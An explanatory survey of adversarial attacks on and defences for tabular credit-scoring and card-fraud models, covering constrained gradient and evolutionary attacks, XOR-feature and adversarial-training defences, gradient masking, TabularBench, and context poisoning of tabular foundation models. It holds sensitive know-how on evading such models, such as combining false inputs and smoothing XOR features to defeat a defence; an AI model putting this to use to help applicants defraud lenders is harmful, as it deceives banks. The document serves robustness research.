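The Twente tests allowed altered records that break feature constraints. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg built attacks that must obey such constraints, first for a bank's own system and then for Lending Club loans. They used the attacks to test adversarial training and a second defence, which adds features to the model and links them to the existing ones through new constraints.

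### A bank's overdraft system

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) tested the system that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, had built to decide overdraft requests. When a payment would take an account below zero, a random forest of 500 trees either approves the overdraft or recommends refusal. Staff re-examine refusals and can overrule them, but approvals go through automatically, and the bank learns that an approval was wrong only when the customer fails to repay.

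The model used 46 features, of which the researchers treated 16 as mutable, and had an AUC of 0.88 on test data. The real features are covered by a confidentiality agreement, so the paper illustrates the bank's constraints with a stand-in example, a debt ratio that must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income.

The researchers first tried three existing attacks. One, which works directly on decision trees, changed the decision in 75% of cases. The other two, PGD and CW2, need a gradient, which a forest does not have, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked that. PGD succeeded in 17% of cases and CW2 in 80%. But every altered record broke at least one of the bank's constraints, so none of the three attacks succeeded within the rules.

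Their own attack was a genetic algorithm that made 40 altered versions of a refused request, kept the better ones, recombined them, added random changes and repeated this for 10,000 generations. It scored each version by a weighted sum of four things: the risk the model assigned to the request, the distance from the true record, the size of the overdraft, and how far the record broke the constraints. Breaking the constraints had by far the largest weight.

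The search turned 8.45% of 4,000 correctly refused requests into valid, approved overdrafts of more than 1,000 currency units. All four terms mattered. Without the distance term, no record satisfied the constraints, probably because the search starts from a real, valid record and rarely finds another valid one if it moves far away. Running the attack on all 4,000 requests took about 24 days, or nearly nine minutes per request.

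Ghamizi and colleagues then retrained the forest on 4,000 of the successful records, labelled as requests to refuse, and ran the search on 4,000 new requests, but it found no valid attack. The search targeted the retrained model, so the attacker adapted to that extent, but the search settings were unchanged. Ghamizi and colleagues claim only that the system resists this attack under similar conditions.

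The paper doesn't report how the retrained forest performs on clean data. During its trial, it ran alongside the original forest, and an overdraft that the original approved but the retrained one refused counted as a likely attack. The usefulness of this alarm depends on how often the two models disagree about honest customers, which the paper also doesn't report.

### Why PGD produces impossible loans

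Simonetto and colleagues extended the method to public data, including Lending Club loans. They built their own features because most of the ready-made versions they found leaked the outcome, a problem that probably also inflated the Twente scores. Their model had 47 inputs, and the attacks had to make defaulted loans look safe within an overall limit of 0.2 on changes to features scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes only one feature can therefore move it by up to a fifth of its range.

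Ordinary PGD fails here because it changes each feature independently, according to that feature's own slope. The instalment formula, for example, holds only for exact combinations of values, and separate changes to the loan amount and the instalment will almost never produce one.

The researchers first tried to repair the records afterwards, with a mathematical solver that looked for the nearest valid loan. The solver usually found none within the budget, and the neural network correctly classified all the loans it did find.

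Their next attack, constrained PGD, includes the rules in the quantity that it maximises:

L(f(x + δ), y) − Σ penaltyᵢ(x + δ)

Each penalty measures how far the record is from obeying one constraint. For the impossible $9,000 loan in the earlier example, the penalty is the gap between the stated and correct instalments, which is 33.21 before any scaling. The penalty for an inequality is zero unless the record breaks it.

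Gradient steps can reliably minimise only some of these penalties. Constrained PGD uses the convex ones, for which any local minimum is also the global minimum, and corrects the features in the remaining constraints separately. The instalment formula multiplies features together, which makes its penalty non-convex, so the attack corrects its features separately.

The last attack was an evolutionary search like the one used on the bank. It starts with identical copies of the true record and treats risk, distance and total penalty as separate goals, so they don't need weights. Cordy, who worked on both studies, explained in TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022) that the search has an advantage because it can count broken constraints directly when it compares candidates, while a gradient attack needs a differentiable loss.

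The table gives the results against the undefended neural network, as percentages of the 4,000 loans attacked.

| Attack | Constraints satisfied | Decision changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| PGD with solver | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constrained PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Evolutionary search | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |

Constrained PGD usually produced a valid loan and sometimes fooled the model, but it seldom did both at once. If the two outcomes had been independent, both would have occurred in about 13.6% of cases. The actual rate was lower, so the changes that fool the model seem to be the ones that break the rules. Doubling the number of steps to 2,000 raised the success rate only to 10.75%.

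Studies disagree about whether feature constraints protect a model by themselves. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, concluded that constrained data were as vulnerable as unconstrained data, because an attacker who controlled only five random features still succeeded about half the time. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) argued the opposite, and in one of its experiments enforcing the constraints restored a model's accuracy by 34%. On the Lending Club network, requiring attacks to obey the constraints lowered the evolutionary search's success rate by only 2.4 percentage points, but PGD then failed completely. Much of the apparent protection from constraints may therefore come from testing with attacks that handle them badly.

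### Binary features that have to agree

If constraints hinder attacks, a lender might benefit from adding more. Simonetto and colleagues paired up mutable features and gave the model a new binary feature for each pair. This feature is the exclusive or (XOR) of the pair: it is 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its average in the training data, and 0 otherwise. Each new feature adds a constraint, because it must match the two values it is computed from.

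Suppose the average applicant declares an income of $75,000 and owes $16,000 on credit cards. An applicant who earns $70,000 and owes $20,000 is above average on one of these two amounts, so the added feature is 1. Suppose also that the log-odds of default fall by 0.12 for each extra $10,000 of income, by 0.05 for each $5,000 less in card debt, and by 0.10 when the added feature is 1.

| Record | Income | Card debt | Added feature | Change in log-odds |
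|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | $70,000 | $20,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Income overstated | $80,000 | $20,000 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Income overstated, debt understated | $80,000 | $15,000 | 1 | −0.17 |

Overstating income gains the applicant 0.12 but switches the added feature to 0, which takes away 0.10. An attacker who edits the model's inputs directly cannot avoid this loss by leaving the feature at 1, because the record would then be inconsistent. But a second lie, about card debt, switches the feature back to 1, and the applicant keeps the full gain from both lies. The defence therefore removes most of the gain from some single lies but does not stop applicants from combining them.

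It can also penalise honest applicants. In this example, someone with $20,000 of card debt gets a noticeably worse score when their income really rises from $74,999 to $75,000.

The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of features, so the researchers paired only the most important mutable features. They ranked these by approximate SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input features. For a model with 47 inputs, their limit on the number of pairs allows five features, which make ten pairs.

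The lender's own software calculates the added features, so they stay consistent without any effort from a real applicant. Consistency hinders only the attacker assumed in the test, who edits the finished list of inputs. Any protection against an ordinary dishonest applicant has to come from how the added features change the score, as in the second row of the table.

### Results on the neural network

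Simonetto and colleagues compared the added features with adversarial retraining. They attacked training records of defaulters, added the successful forgeries to the clean data with their true labels, and retrained the model. This method is simpler than the loop described earlier, which makes new forgeries as the model changes. They then ran new attacks on each defended model. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded.

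| Defence | Constrained PGD | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 97.48 |
| Retraining on constrained PGD | 8.78 | 94.90 |
| Retraining on the search | 2.70 | 85.20 |
| Retraining on the search, more examples | not tested | 82.00 |
| Added features | 0.00 | 80.43 |
| Added features and retraining | not tested | 77.43 |

The last figure is 77.43% in the paper's main table but 77.23% in its text and appendix. The retraining for the two rows with "not tested" used 94,000 forged records, about three times as many as the other retraining runs.

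No defence did well against the search, and even the combination left more than three in four loans open to manipulation. Retraining on the weaker attack was almost useless against the stronger one, so a lender that generates its training examples with a convenient gradient method may gain very little protection.

The test was demanding because the attacker knew the added features and the rules they had to obey, and had a budget of 0.2, four times the 0.05 used to generate the retraining examples. The larger budget is reasonable, since applicants' lies can be bigger than a lender expected. But the retrained network therefore faced larger changes than any it had learned from, and the results don't show how well it resists changes of 0.05 or less.

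Retraining did slow the search, which reached a success rate of 84% in 12 generations against the undefended network but needed 100 against the retrained one. The delay matters if an attacker has to submit each candidate to the lender as a real application, but much less if the attacker can run the search overnight on a copy or good imitation of the model.

### Gradient masking

The added features cut the success rate of constrained PGD from 9.85% to zero, but the evolutionary search still succeeded in four cases out of five. PGD therefore failed because of gradient masking, and testing with it alone would have made the defence look perfect.

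The researchers chose XOR because it is not differentiable. In the example, raising income from $70,000 to $74,000 leaves the added feature at 1, and going past $75,000 switches it to 0. The slope is zero on both sides of the average and undefined at the jump, so an attacker cannot use the gradient to predict when the constraint will change or to work out how to satisfy it. According to Simonetto and colleagues, constrained PGD failed because it could no longer produce valid records. The gradient masking is therefore in the rules the record must obey rather than in the network's score.

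In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image-classifier defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found the problem in seven, which relied on gradients that were broken or useless. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

One of those defences, thermometer encoding, closely resembles the added loan features. It replaces a pixel's brightness with a row of binary digits, each recording whether the brightness exceeds a certain threshold. The encoded model kept 50% accuracy under its inventors' own attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% with the same budget. When they attacked a version that also used adversarial training, accuracy fell from the published 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone.

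Their method runs the real model forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when it calculates the gradient. An attacker could do the same with the XOR features. Let a and b be numbers between 0 and 1 that rise smoothly as income and card debt pass their averages. Then

added feature ≈ a + b − 2ab

which gives the right answer whenever a and b are exactly 0 or 1. If the attacker has raised income so that a and b are both 0.73, the slope with respect to b is 1 − 2 × 0.73 = −0.46. The negative sign means that understating card debt pushes the feature back towards 1, which is the second lie in the worked example. Simonetto and colleagues did not test an attack of this kind. Their attacker knew about the defence, but the attack itself was not redesigned to get around it.

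According to Athalye and colleagues, one sign of masking is that a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one. A white-box attacker has all of a black-box attacker's information and more, so should never do worse. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers who see this pattern to examine the records that only the gradient-free attack breaks and find out why the gradient-based attack misses them.

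By that standard, the gradient attack did poorly even before any defence was added, reaching 9.85% against the search's 97.48%. Later work confirmed that the attack was at fault. Simonetto's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (2024), describes a gradient attack that adjusts its step size and, after each step, recalculates any feature defined by a formula. On Lending Club data and with a larger budget, it cut the accuracy of five neural networks on bad loans from 66–70% to between 0.2% and 55.5%, while the original constrained PGD had no effect on any of them. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy then combined this attack with the evolutionary search in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*.

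Those five networks did not have the XOR features. But the constraint on an XOR feature is the kind of formula that the new attack recalculates, so keeping the record consistent should no longer be difficult. Simonetto concedes in the thesis that adaptive attacks could defeat the added features.

The search's success rate also fell, by 17 percentage points, even though it uses no gradients, so masking does not explain everything. Some of that drop may be real protection, as in the worked example, where one lie undoes the benefit of another, but some may occur only because the search has to keep ten more features consistent within 100 generations, which a real applicant would not have to do.

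### Why the random forest gained more

The same defences appeared to work far better on the random forest trained on the same loans. Without a defence, the search succeeded against 41.51% of loans. The rate was 3.90% after retraining, 19.73% with added features and 0.77% with both, or about 31 of 4,000 loans.

The paper's other datasets show that forests are not always easier to defend than neural networks. The table gives the search's success rate against forests on four tasks.

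| Defence | Loans | Botnet traffic | Malware | Phishing addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.51 | 5.41 | 39.30 | 31.89 |
| Retraining | 3.90 | 4.67 | 37.69 | 22.14 |
| Added features | 19.73 | 6.63 | 28.52 | 20.99 |
| Both | 0.77 | 4.67 | 28.98 | 15.94 |

Retraining hardly helped the forest trained on malware data, though it had started out about as vulnerable as the loan forest. The biggest gain was for a neural network trained on botnet traffic, where retraining reduced the search attack's success rate from 100% to 0.8% and added features reduced it to zero. The gain depends on the combination of data, model and attack, so a lender cannot assume that its own forest will behave like the loan forest tested here.

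One likely reason for the loan result is that the search was not very good at attacking forests to begin with. A forest's score changes only when a value crosses a threshold in one of its trees, so a small change to the record that crosses no threshold gives the search no indication of progress. The undefended forest already withstood more than half the attacks, although it ranked borrowers no better than the network did.

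In his thesis, Simonetto trained another forest on Lending Club data and attacked it in two ways, with a larger budget than in the earlier study. Under direct search, the forest still classified 22.3% of bad loans correctly, compared with 64.3% without an attack. He also forged records to fool neural networks and then tested them on the forest, which classified only 5.3% correctly in the most effective set. The direct search therefore missed many manipulations that would have worked, and the 41.51% in the earlier study probably understates how vulnerable the undefended forest was.

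Retraining may have made the search even harder. All the forged records in the training data are labelled "default", and trees can easily isolate a small region of the data with a few thresholds. If the search tends to produce records in the same unusual regions, the retrained forest can learn to treat those regions as risky. A new search then has to find records elsewhere that the forest will accept, with little guidance from the score and only 100 generations. Forged records from another source might not fall in those regions.

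This explanation is an inference, but it can be tested by forging records against neural networks and trying them on the defended forest. Until then, the 0.77% measures resistance to only one search algorithm. The bank's retrained forest, with no successful attacks in 4,000, needs the same test.

### The check on clean performance

Simonetto and colleagues report that models with the added features performed about as well on clean data as those without them, but give no figures. This is plausible because the XOR features add no information and the original inputs are all still there, so a model can give the new features little weight if they do not help it predict.

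A difference that matters to a lender could still count as "similar", because the jumps in the added features most affect applicants close to the averages. The check also covers only the added features, not retraining or the two defences combined, although retraining produced the forest's largest gain from a single defence.

Retraining on forged records can lead a lender to refuse more honest applicants, which AUC would not reveal. About 20% of the 915,000 loans in the training set ended in default. Adding 94,000 forged records, all labelled as defaults, raises that share to about 27%. A model trained on such data will tend to estimate higher probabilities of default for everyone. If the lender keeps its old cut-off, it will refuse more applicants, and an attacker will have to lower a forged record's estimated risk by more to get it approved. The attack success rate would then fall even if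 the model were no better at resisting manipulation. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare the models at cut-offs that refuse the same share of honest applicants.

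## TabularBench: defended tabular models under a stronger attack

The evolutionary search in the last section was stronger than the gradient attack but slower. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) combined the search with an improved gradient attack and tested the combination on more than 200 neural networks for tabular data, some of them defended. The five tasks were scoring Lending Club loans, detecting botnet traffic, malware and phishing addresses, and predicting whether intensive-care patients would survive.

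The networks follow five designs. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, like the transformer in the Twente experiment. RLN learns a separate penalty for each weight, STG learns gates that can switch features off, and VIME first learns to fill in missing values. The researchers trained each design both normally and with PGD-based adversarial training.

TabularBench also tests synthetic data as a defence. Generators trained on the real records produced a hundred artificial records for each real one, and every training batch contained equal numbers of both. The generators include CTGAN, which trains one network to produce artificial records and another to distinguish them from real ones, and the simpler Cutmix, which combines half the features of one record with half those of another from the same class. In principle, training on the extra records exposes the model to more of the region an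 attacker might search.

### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

The attack begins with a gradient method that modifies the earlier constrained PGD in four ways:

1. It starts once from the true record and once from a random point within the budget, in case the first start leads only to impossible loans.
2. After every step it recalculates any feature that a formula defines, such as the instalment.
3. Each step keeps part of the previous step's direction, which carries the attack past small obstacles.
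4. Steps begin large, and the attack halves them at set checkpoints if progress has slowed.

On the loan dataset, VIME still refused 17.9% of defaulters under the gradient attack without the recalculation, but only 2.6% with it. On the other datasets, leaving out the recalculation made almost no difference.

The evolutionary search then runs only on records whose classification the gradient method failed to change. Running the gradient method first saves time because it takes one to five seconds on a set of loans, while the search alone takes 49 to 124 seconds on the same set. The standard budget is an overall distance of 0.5, two and a half times the limit in the earlier Lending Club tests.

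### Results on the loan data

For loans, the benchmark's "accuracy" is the percentage of defaulted loans that the model refuses. Each cell below gives the accuracy on unaltered applications, then the accuracy under the full attack. The last column uses whichever generator gave the highest accuracy under attack.

| Design | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and synthetic data |
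|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 / 7.9 | 73.9 / 70.3 | 79.5 / 78.5 (CTGAN) |
| RLN | 68.3 / 0.0 | 69.5 / 63.0 | 67.0 / 64.3 (TVAE) |
| VIME | 67.0 / 2.4 | 65.5 / 10.4 | 78.9 / 76.8 (CTGAN) |
| STG | 66.4 / 53.6 | 15.6 / 12.1 | 82.0 / 81.2 (CTGAN) |
| TabNet | 67.4 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100 / 100 (GOGGLE) |

With standard training, the five designs are almost equally good at refusing defaulters, but four of them fail almost completely under attack. Adversarial training protects TabTransformer and RLN. This works much better than the earlier retraining on constrained PGD, which barely slowed the search. One likely reason is that ordinary PGD ignores the loan formulas and so changes the record in every direction. A model that withstands all changes within a budget also withstands the few that produce a valid loan.

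VIME gained little from adversarial training alone, but when synthetic data from any of the six generators was added, it refused at least 52.9% of defaulters under attack. Most of the generators hurt RLN. Adding GOGGLE's synthetic loans cut the share of defaulters it refused under attack from 63.0% to 32.0%, and hardly changed the share it refused when applications were unaltered. Synthetic data without adversarial training barely helped any design except STG, which was already fairly robust.

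TabNet's perfect score is worthless because the model refuses every borrower. Its accuracy over all borrowers is 20.1%, exactly the share of loans that defaulted. The adversarially trained TabNet in the middle column approves every borrower. Its AUC is still 0.656, so it can rank borrowers to some extent, and a lender could have recovered a usable model by moving the cut-off. The benchmark tested it only at a cut-off where it refused nobody, so the attack had no refusals to overturn.

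### What the added robustness costs honest borrowers

A less extreme version of the same problem affects the CTGAN results. The number of good borrowers each model turns away can be calculated from the benchmark's tables, which give overall accuracy and the share of defaulters refused. TabNet is left out because its defended versions refused almost nobody or everybody.

| Design | Good borrowers refused: standard | Adversarial | Adversarial and CTGAN | Adversarial and TVAE | Defaulters refused under attack: adversarial and TVAE |
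|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 38% | 45% | 54% | 40% | 66.5% |
| RLN | 37% | 39% | 46% | 38% | 64.3% |
| VIME | 36% | 35% | 53% | 39% | 66.1% |
| STG | 36% | 6% | 58% | 39% | 67.8% |

With CTGAN, three of the four models refuse more than half of the people who would have repaid. They resist manipulation partly because they approve so few applications of any kind. In the paper's statistical tests, the share of defaults was about 29 percentage points higher in CTGAN's synthetic loans than in those from another generator, TableGAN. This may explain the refusals, since extra defaults in the training data can make a model refuse more applicants, as with the forged records in the last section.

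TVAE, a generator that compresses records and reconstructs them with variations, gives a better trade-off. When it is combined with adversarial training, all four models reject about two-thirds of defaulters under attack, while the share of good borrowers rejected rises by at most about three points and AUC falls by 0.003 to 0.015. The large differences between the designs almost disappear, so a lender using this defence has little reason to choose a network for its robustness.

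That comparison picks the best generator after the test results are known, which makes the generator look better than it is. The clean figures are also identical across the five repetitions behind each result, so the repetitions varied only the attack. Retraining the same model from a different random start might give different results, particularly where adversarial training is as unstable as it was for STG.

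Simonetto and colleagues conclude that CTGAN improves clean performance more than any other generator. On the loan data, this is true only for the share of defaulters refused. Under standard training, CTGAN lowered the AUC of all five designs, and no generator raised the AUC of any design. Simonetto and colleagues also report that after adversarial training, models that do well on clean loans tend to do well under attack, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.15 after standard training. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a model that refuses most applicants scores highly on both measures.

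### How the attack changes the ranking

An attacker who does not know the loan formulas has little effect. When the researchers let the attack ignore feature constraints and then discarded impossible loans, every network refused almost as many defaulters as without an attack. The undefended RLN still refused 68.3% of defaulters, the same share as without an attack, but it refused none when the attack respected the constraints.

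The choice of attack algorithm also matters. In the paper that introduced the combined attack, Simonetto and colleagues ran its two parts separately against the same undefended networks, and also ran BF*, an older search method. The table gives the percentage of defaulters the networks refused.

| Attack | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
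| BF* | 61.1 | 38.9 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 49.0 |
| Gradient part | 27.1 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 55.5 | 6.3 |
| Evolutionary part | 10.7 | 0.8 | 24.1 | 55.4 | 0.8 |
| Combined | 7.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 53.6 | 0.4 |

Someone who tested only with BF* would choose TabTransformer, even though the combined attack almost always defeats it. VIME ranks second under the evolutionary search and fourth under the gradient attack. BF* was also the slowest attack, taking 147 to 754 seconds, so a longer computation does not guarantee a stronger test.

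The loan results hardly change when the search runs longer, but some of the botnet results get much worse. An undefended RLN caught 94.0% of attacked botnet traffic when the search ran for the standard 100 generations, 24.1% after 200 and none after 1,000. At the standard setting, this model looks like one of the most robust in the benchmark.

STG refused 38.5% of attacked defaulters at a perturbation budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 5. A larger budget should never help the defender, because it permits every smaller change too. The attack evidently searches the larger space less effectively, and it misses changes that would have got at least a tenth of the attacked defaulters approved. BF* also did slightly better than the combined attack against STG at the standard budget. The benchmark's figures are therefore upper limits on robustness, and a better attack may lower them.

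### Constrained Adversarial Perturbation

One candidate, *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, October 2025), looks for the smallest change to a record that fools the model and satisfies the constraints. Constrained PGD adds up its penalties with fixed weights. The new method gives each constraint its own weight and raises that weight while the record violates the constraint. It treats the requirement that the model be fooled in the same way, so it can concentrate on whichever condition is hard to meet.

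Nishad and colleagues compared the new attack with the evolutionary search on an undefended network trained on Lending Club loans, with a budget of 0.4. When both methods ran for 300 steps and the search kept a small population of candidate records, the new attack succeeded in 45.2% of cases, the search in 19.4% and ordinary PGD in none. With 625 steps and a population ten times larger, the search succeeded in 69.4% of cases and the new attack in 56.6%, though each step of the search took about six times as long. Which attack is stronger thus depends on how much computing power the tester has, and a benchmark that runs attacks in order of speed, as TabularBench does, could use both.

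The method also has a universal version, which computes one set of changes and applies it to every record. This version is more worrying for a lender, since a broker could sell the same changes to many applicants. It worked on only 2.9% of loans in the test set, compared with 75.4% of records from networked medical devices, plausibly because a valid change to a loan depends on that loan's amount, rate and term. The records attacked were "normal" ones, which in credit data would presumably mean repaid loans. If so, the attack made good borrowers look risky, and the low figure is little evidence of how well it would work for defaulters who want to look safe.

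### Tabular foundation models

TabularBench predates the spread of tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which their developers train once on huge numbers of artificial tables. A lender then gives the model up to several thousand past loans with their outcomes, called the context, and the model scores new applicants by comparing them with the context, without further training.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran the Constrained Adaptive Attack on TabPFN's second version and TabICL. On loans, the attack cut the share of defaulters refused from 59.7% to 9.0% for TabPFN and from 59.6% to 10.2% for TabICL, so both models are about as fragile as the undefended networks.

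These figures assume that the attacker has the model and the lender's exact context. When the researchers forged records against a copy of TabPFN holding other loans from the same source, the real model refused 32.6% of them. It refused 46.0% when the copy held only a tenth of the true context. Keeping the context secret may be easy, but it does not protect against every substitute model. TabPFN refused only 9.9% of records forged against a VIME network trained on Lending Club data, nearly as few as in the direct attack.

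Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. Adversarial fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, as in ordinary adversarial training. Their alternative changes the context instead of the weights. They split the context into five parts, attack each part while the model uses the others as its reference, and put the altered records back with their true labels. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds, so the context fills with defaulters' records altered to look safe. Each round starts from the original records, so the changes do not accumulate. The table shows the percentage of defaulters refused.

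| Defence | TabPFN, gradient part | TabPFN, full attack | TabICL, gradient part | TabICL, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 9.0 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the full attack | 20.6 | 12.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
| Context altered by the gradient part | 42.0 | 14.7 | 47.1 | 20.8 |
| Context altered by the full attack | 49.3 | 41.2 | 51.2 | 39.6 |

The two altered contexts perform similarly against the gradient part of the attack alone, but the one that takes less compute loses most of its benefit under the full attack. The better one barely reduces performance on clean data. TabPFN's AUC falls from 0.712 to 0.710, and by the same calculation as before, it refuses about 31% of good borrowers instead of 30%. It is still much less robust than the adversarially trained TabTransformer and RLN, although those refuse more good borrowers on clean data.

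*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost, a popular form of gradient-boosted trees, on clean data and under eight kinds of disturbance. TabPFN had the higher average score every time, though one difference was within the margin of error. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found TabPFN stable when the data contained irrelevant features or wrong labels. Neither result settles the question of robustness in credit scoring or contradicts the loan tests, because a model can perform well on average on disturbed data and still be fooled by an attacker who picks the changes for each application.

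Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested the newer TabPFN-2.5 on network traffic in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. They forged records against a small neural network trained to imitate the model's probabilities. In most settings, these records fooled TabPFN-2.5 more often than random changes of the same size did, though the attack did not have to respect feature constraints. They also planted ten mislabelled records with the same artificial marker in a context of 2,000. TabPFN-2.5 then accepted 95.9% of malicious records with that marker, and TabICL accepted 99.7%. This second attack is poisoning rather than evasion, but it matters to a lender that plans to refresh its context with recent loans or fill it with altered ones as a defence. A simple range check would catch the fixed form of the marker, which sets features to ten standard deviations above average.

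"Robust" has more than one meaning in this literature. Peroni, Le and Sheinin use "adversarial training" in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) and *RAD-TFM* (2026) to mean continued training on artificial datasets that are difficult for the model. This improved TabPFN's accuracy on standard benchmarks, but it was not intended to make the model resistant to falsified inputs.

### Tree ensembles and other gaps

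TabularBench covers only defences built on adversarial training and synthetic data, and Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design attacks for particular defences. This matters less for adversarial training, because the attack already follows the defended model's own gradient. The loan data include only loans that Lending Club approved, so they omit the applicants it rejected, perhaps including some whose lies were easier to detect.

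The benchmark's most important omission for lenders is that it did not attack tree ensembles, although XGBoost had the highest AUC on the clean loan data, 0.723. Djilani and colleagues did attack them, using only the evolutionary search. The share of defaulters refused fell from 67.9% to 10.3% for XGBoost and from 64.6% to 27.5% for a random forest.

The forest's apparent advantage disappeared when the researchers gave it records forged against other models. It refused only 6.5% of defaulters when given the records made for VIME, the same pattern as in Simonetto's thesis. STG, the exception, still refused between 59.8% and 65.1% of defaulters when given records forged against the other eight models, so its robustness is probably not just gradient masking. Its gates may have switched off some features that an applicant can change.

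Many lenders use tree ensembles, but Djilani and colleagues did not train either of theirs to resist the attack. Their figures therefore show how vulnerable these models are, but not how much a defence could reduce that vulnerability.

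## Hardening tree models for card fraud at Feedzai

The loan experiments so far give little guidance on how to train a tree ensemble that resists manipulation. The most detailed financial work on this comes from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software to banks and payment processors, and concerns stolen cards. Feedzai's researchers faced two difficulties that lenders share. Their models are boosted trees, and the people who manipulate those models change the inputs only indirectly.

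### Why trees need other methods

A decision tree sorts each record by a series of thresholds, such as "amount above $500", until it reaches a leaf with a prediction. A change of one cent can be enough to cross a threshold and make the prediction jump. Because trees have no useful gradient, *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on card-fraud and loan models, uses black-box attacks to test XGBoost's robustness and does not count gradient attacks as evidence of it.

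Ordinary training doesn't account for how many records lie close to a threshold. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) illustrate the danger with ten points in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. The best ordinary split classifies eight of them correctly, but an attacker can move any of the ten across the threshold, so the worst-case accuracy is zero. A split on another feature classifies only seven correctly, but all seven stay correct under any change of the same size.

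One remedy is to retrain the model on records altered by an attack that needs no gradient. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports a test of this on cybersecurity data, with added records equal to a quarter of the training set. Accuracy on clean data fell by only 0.001, but the protection was partial, with accuracy under attack at 32% for an attack budget of 0.167 and 7% for a budget of 0.3. The other remedy is to change how the tree chooses its thresholds.

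### Choosing a split under attack

Many tree algorithms choose splits by Gini impurity. If a share p of the payments in a group is fraudulent, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The algorithm tries every threshold on every feature and keeps the split that produces two groups with the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size.

Suppose 200 past payments include 100 frauds, and the tree can split on the payment amount or on the age of the customer's account, which a fraudster cannot change. If it splits on the amount, 90 of the frauds are above the threshold, but 60 of those are so close to it that the fraudster could get below it by spending slightly less.

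| Split | Mostly genuine side | Mostly fraudulent side | Impurity | Worst-case impurity | Accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 90 genuine, 10 fraud | 10 genuine, 90 fraud | 0.18 | 0.47 | 90% | 60% |
| Account age | 75 genuine, 25 fraud | 25 genuine, 75 fraud | 0.375 | 0.375 | 75% | 75% |

In this example, ordinary training splits on the amount, while robust training splits on the account age because its worst-case impurity is lower. This lowers clean accuracy by 15 points.

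To fill in the worst-case column, the algorithm has to work out how many frauds the attacker would move. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, derived a formula for the case where only malicious records move:

x = (L₀(R₁ + I₁) − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀)

L and R are the numbers of payments certain to fall below and above the threshold, I is the number that could fall on either side, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark genuine and fraudulent payments. For the amount, x is (90 × 90 − 10 × 10)/100, or 80. Moving 80 frauds below the threshold would make both groups half fraudulent, so the split would no longer help detect fraud. The attacker can move only 60, and moves them all.

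The formula takes the same time to compute however many payments there are, which makes the method fast. Vos and Verwer (2021) applied it to random forests as well as single trees, with training times of seconds to minutes. Chen and colleagues use a rougher approximation for boosted trees. They calculate the split's quality in four cases (no payments move, all those within reach move left, all move right, or the two sides swap) and keep the worst result.

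Vos and Verwer also let the user set how far and in which direction attackers can change each feature, and what share of attackers will try to evade the model. That share can change which feature gives the better split. If only half of the 60 fraudsters within reach reduce their spending, splitting on the amount has a worst-case impurity of 0.363, slightly lower than splitting on the account age.

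Both methods choose one split at a time without looking ahead, which could lead to a poor tree. In experiments, however, Vos and Verwer found in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that such methods came close to the best achievable result. Across eleven datasets, the effect of hardening on the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' boosted trees on clean data ranged from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 8.5.

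### Robust splits on payment data

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared these methods on a sample of online card payments. They used a solver that finds the exact worst case for a tree ensemble, so the figures below do not depend on how well a particular attack algorithm works.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time (seconds) |
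|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| Forest with Vos and Verwer's splits | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| Forest with Chen and colleagues' splits | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| Boosted trees with Chen and colleagues' splits | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 |
| Robust Boost (a slower boosting method with provable robustness) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 |

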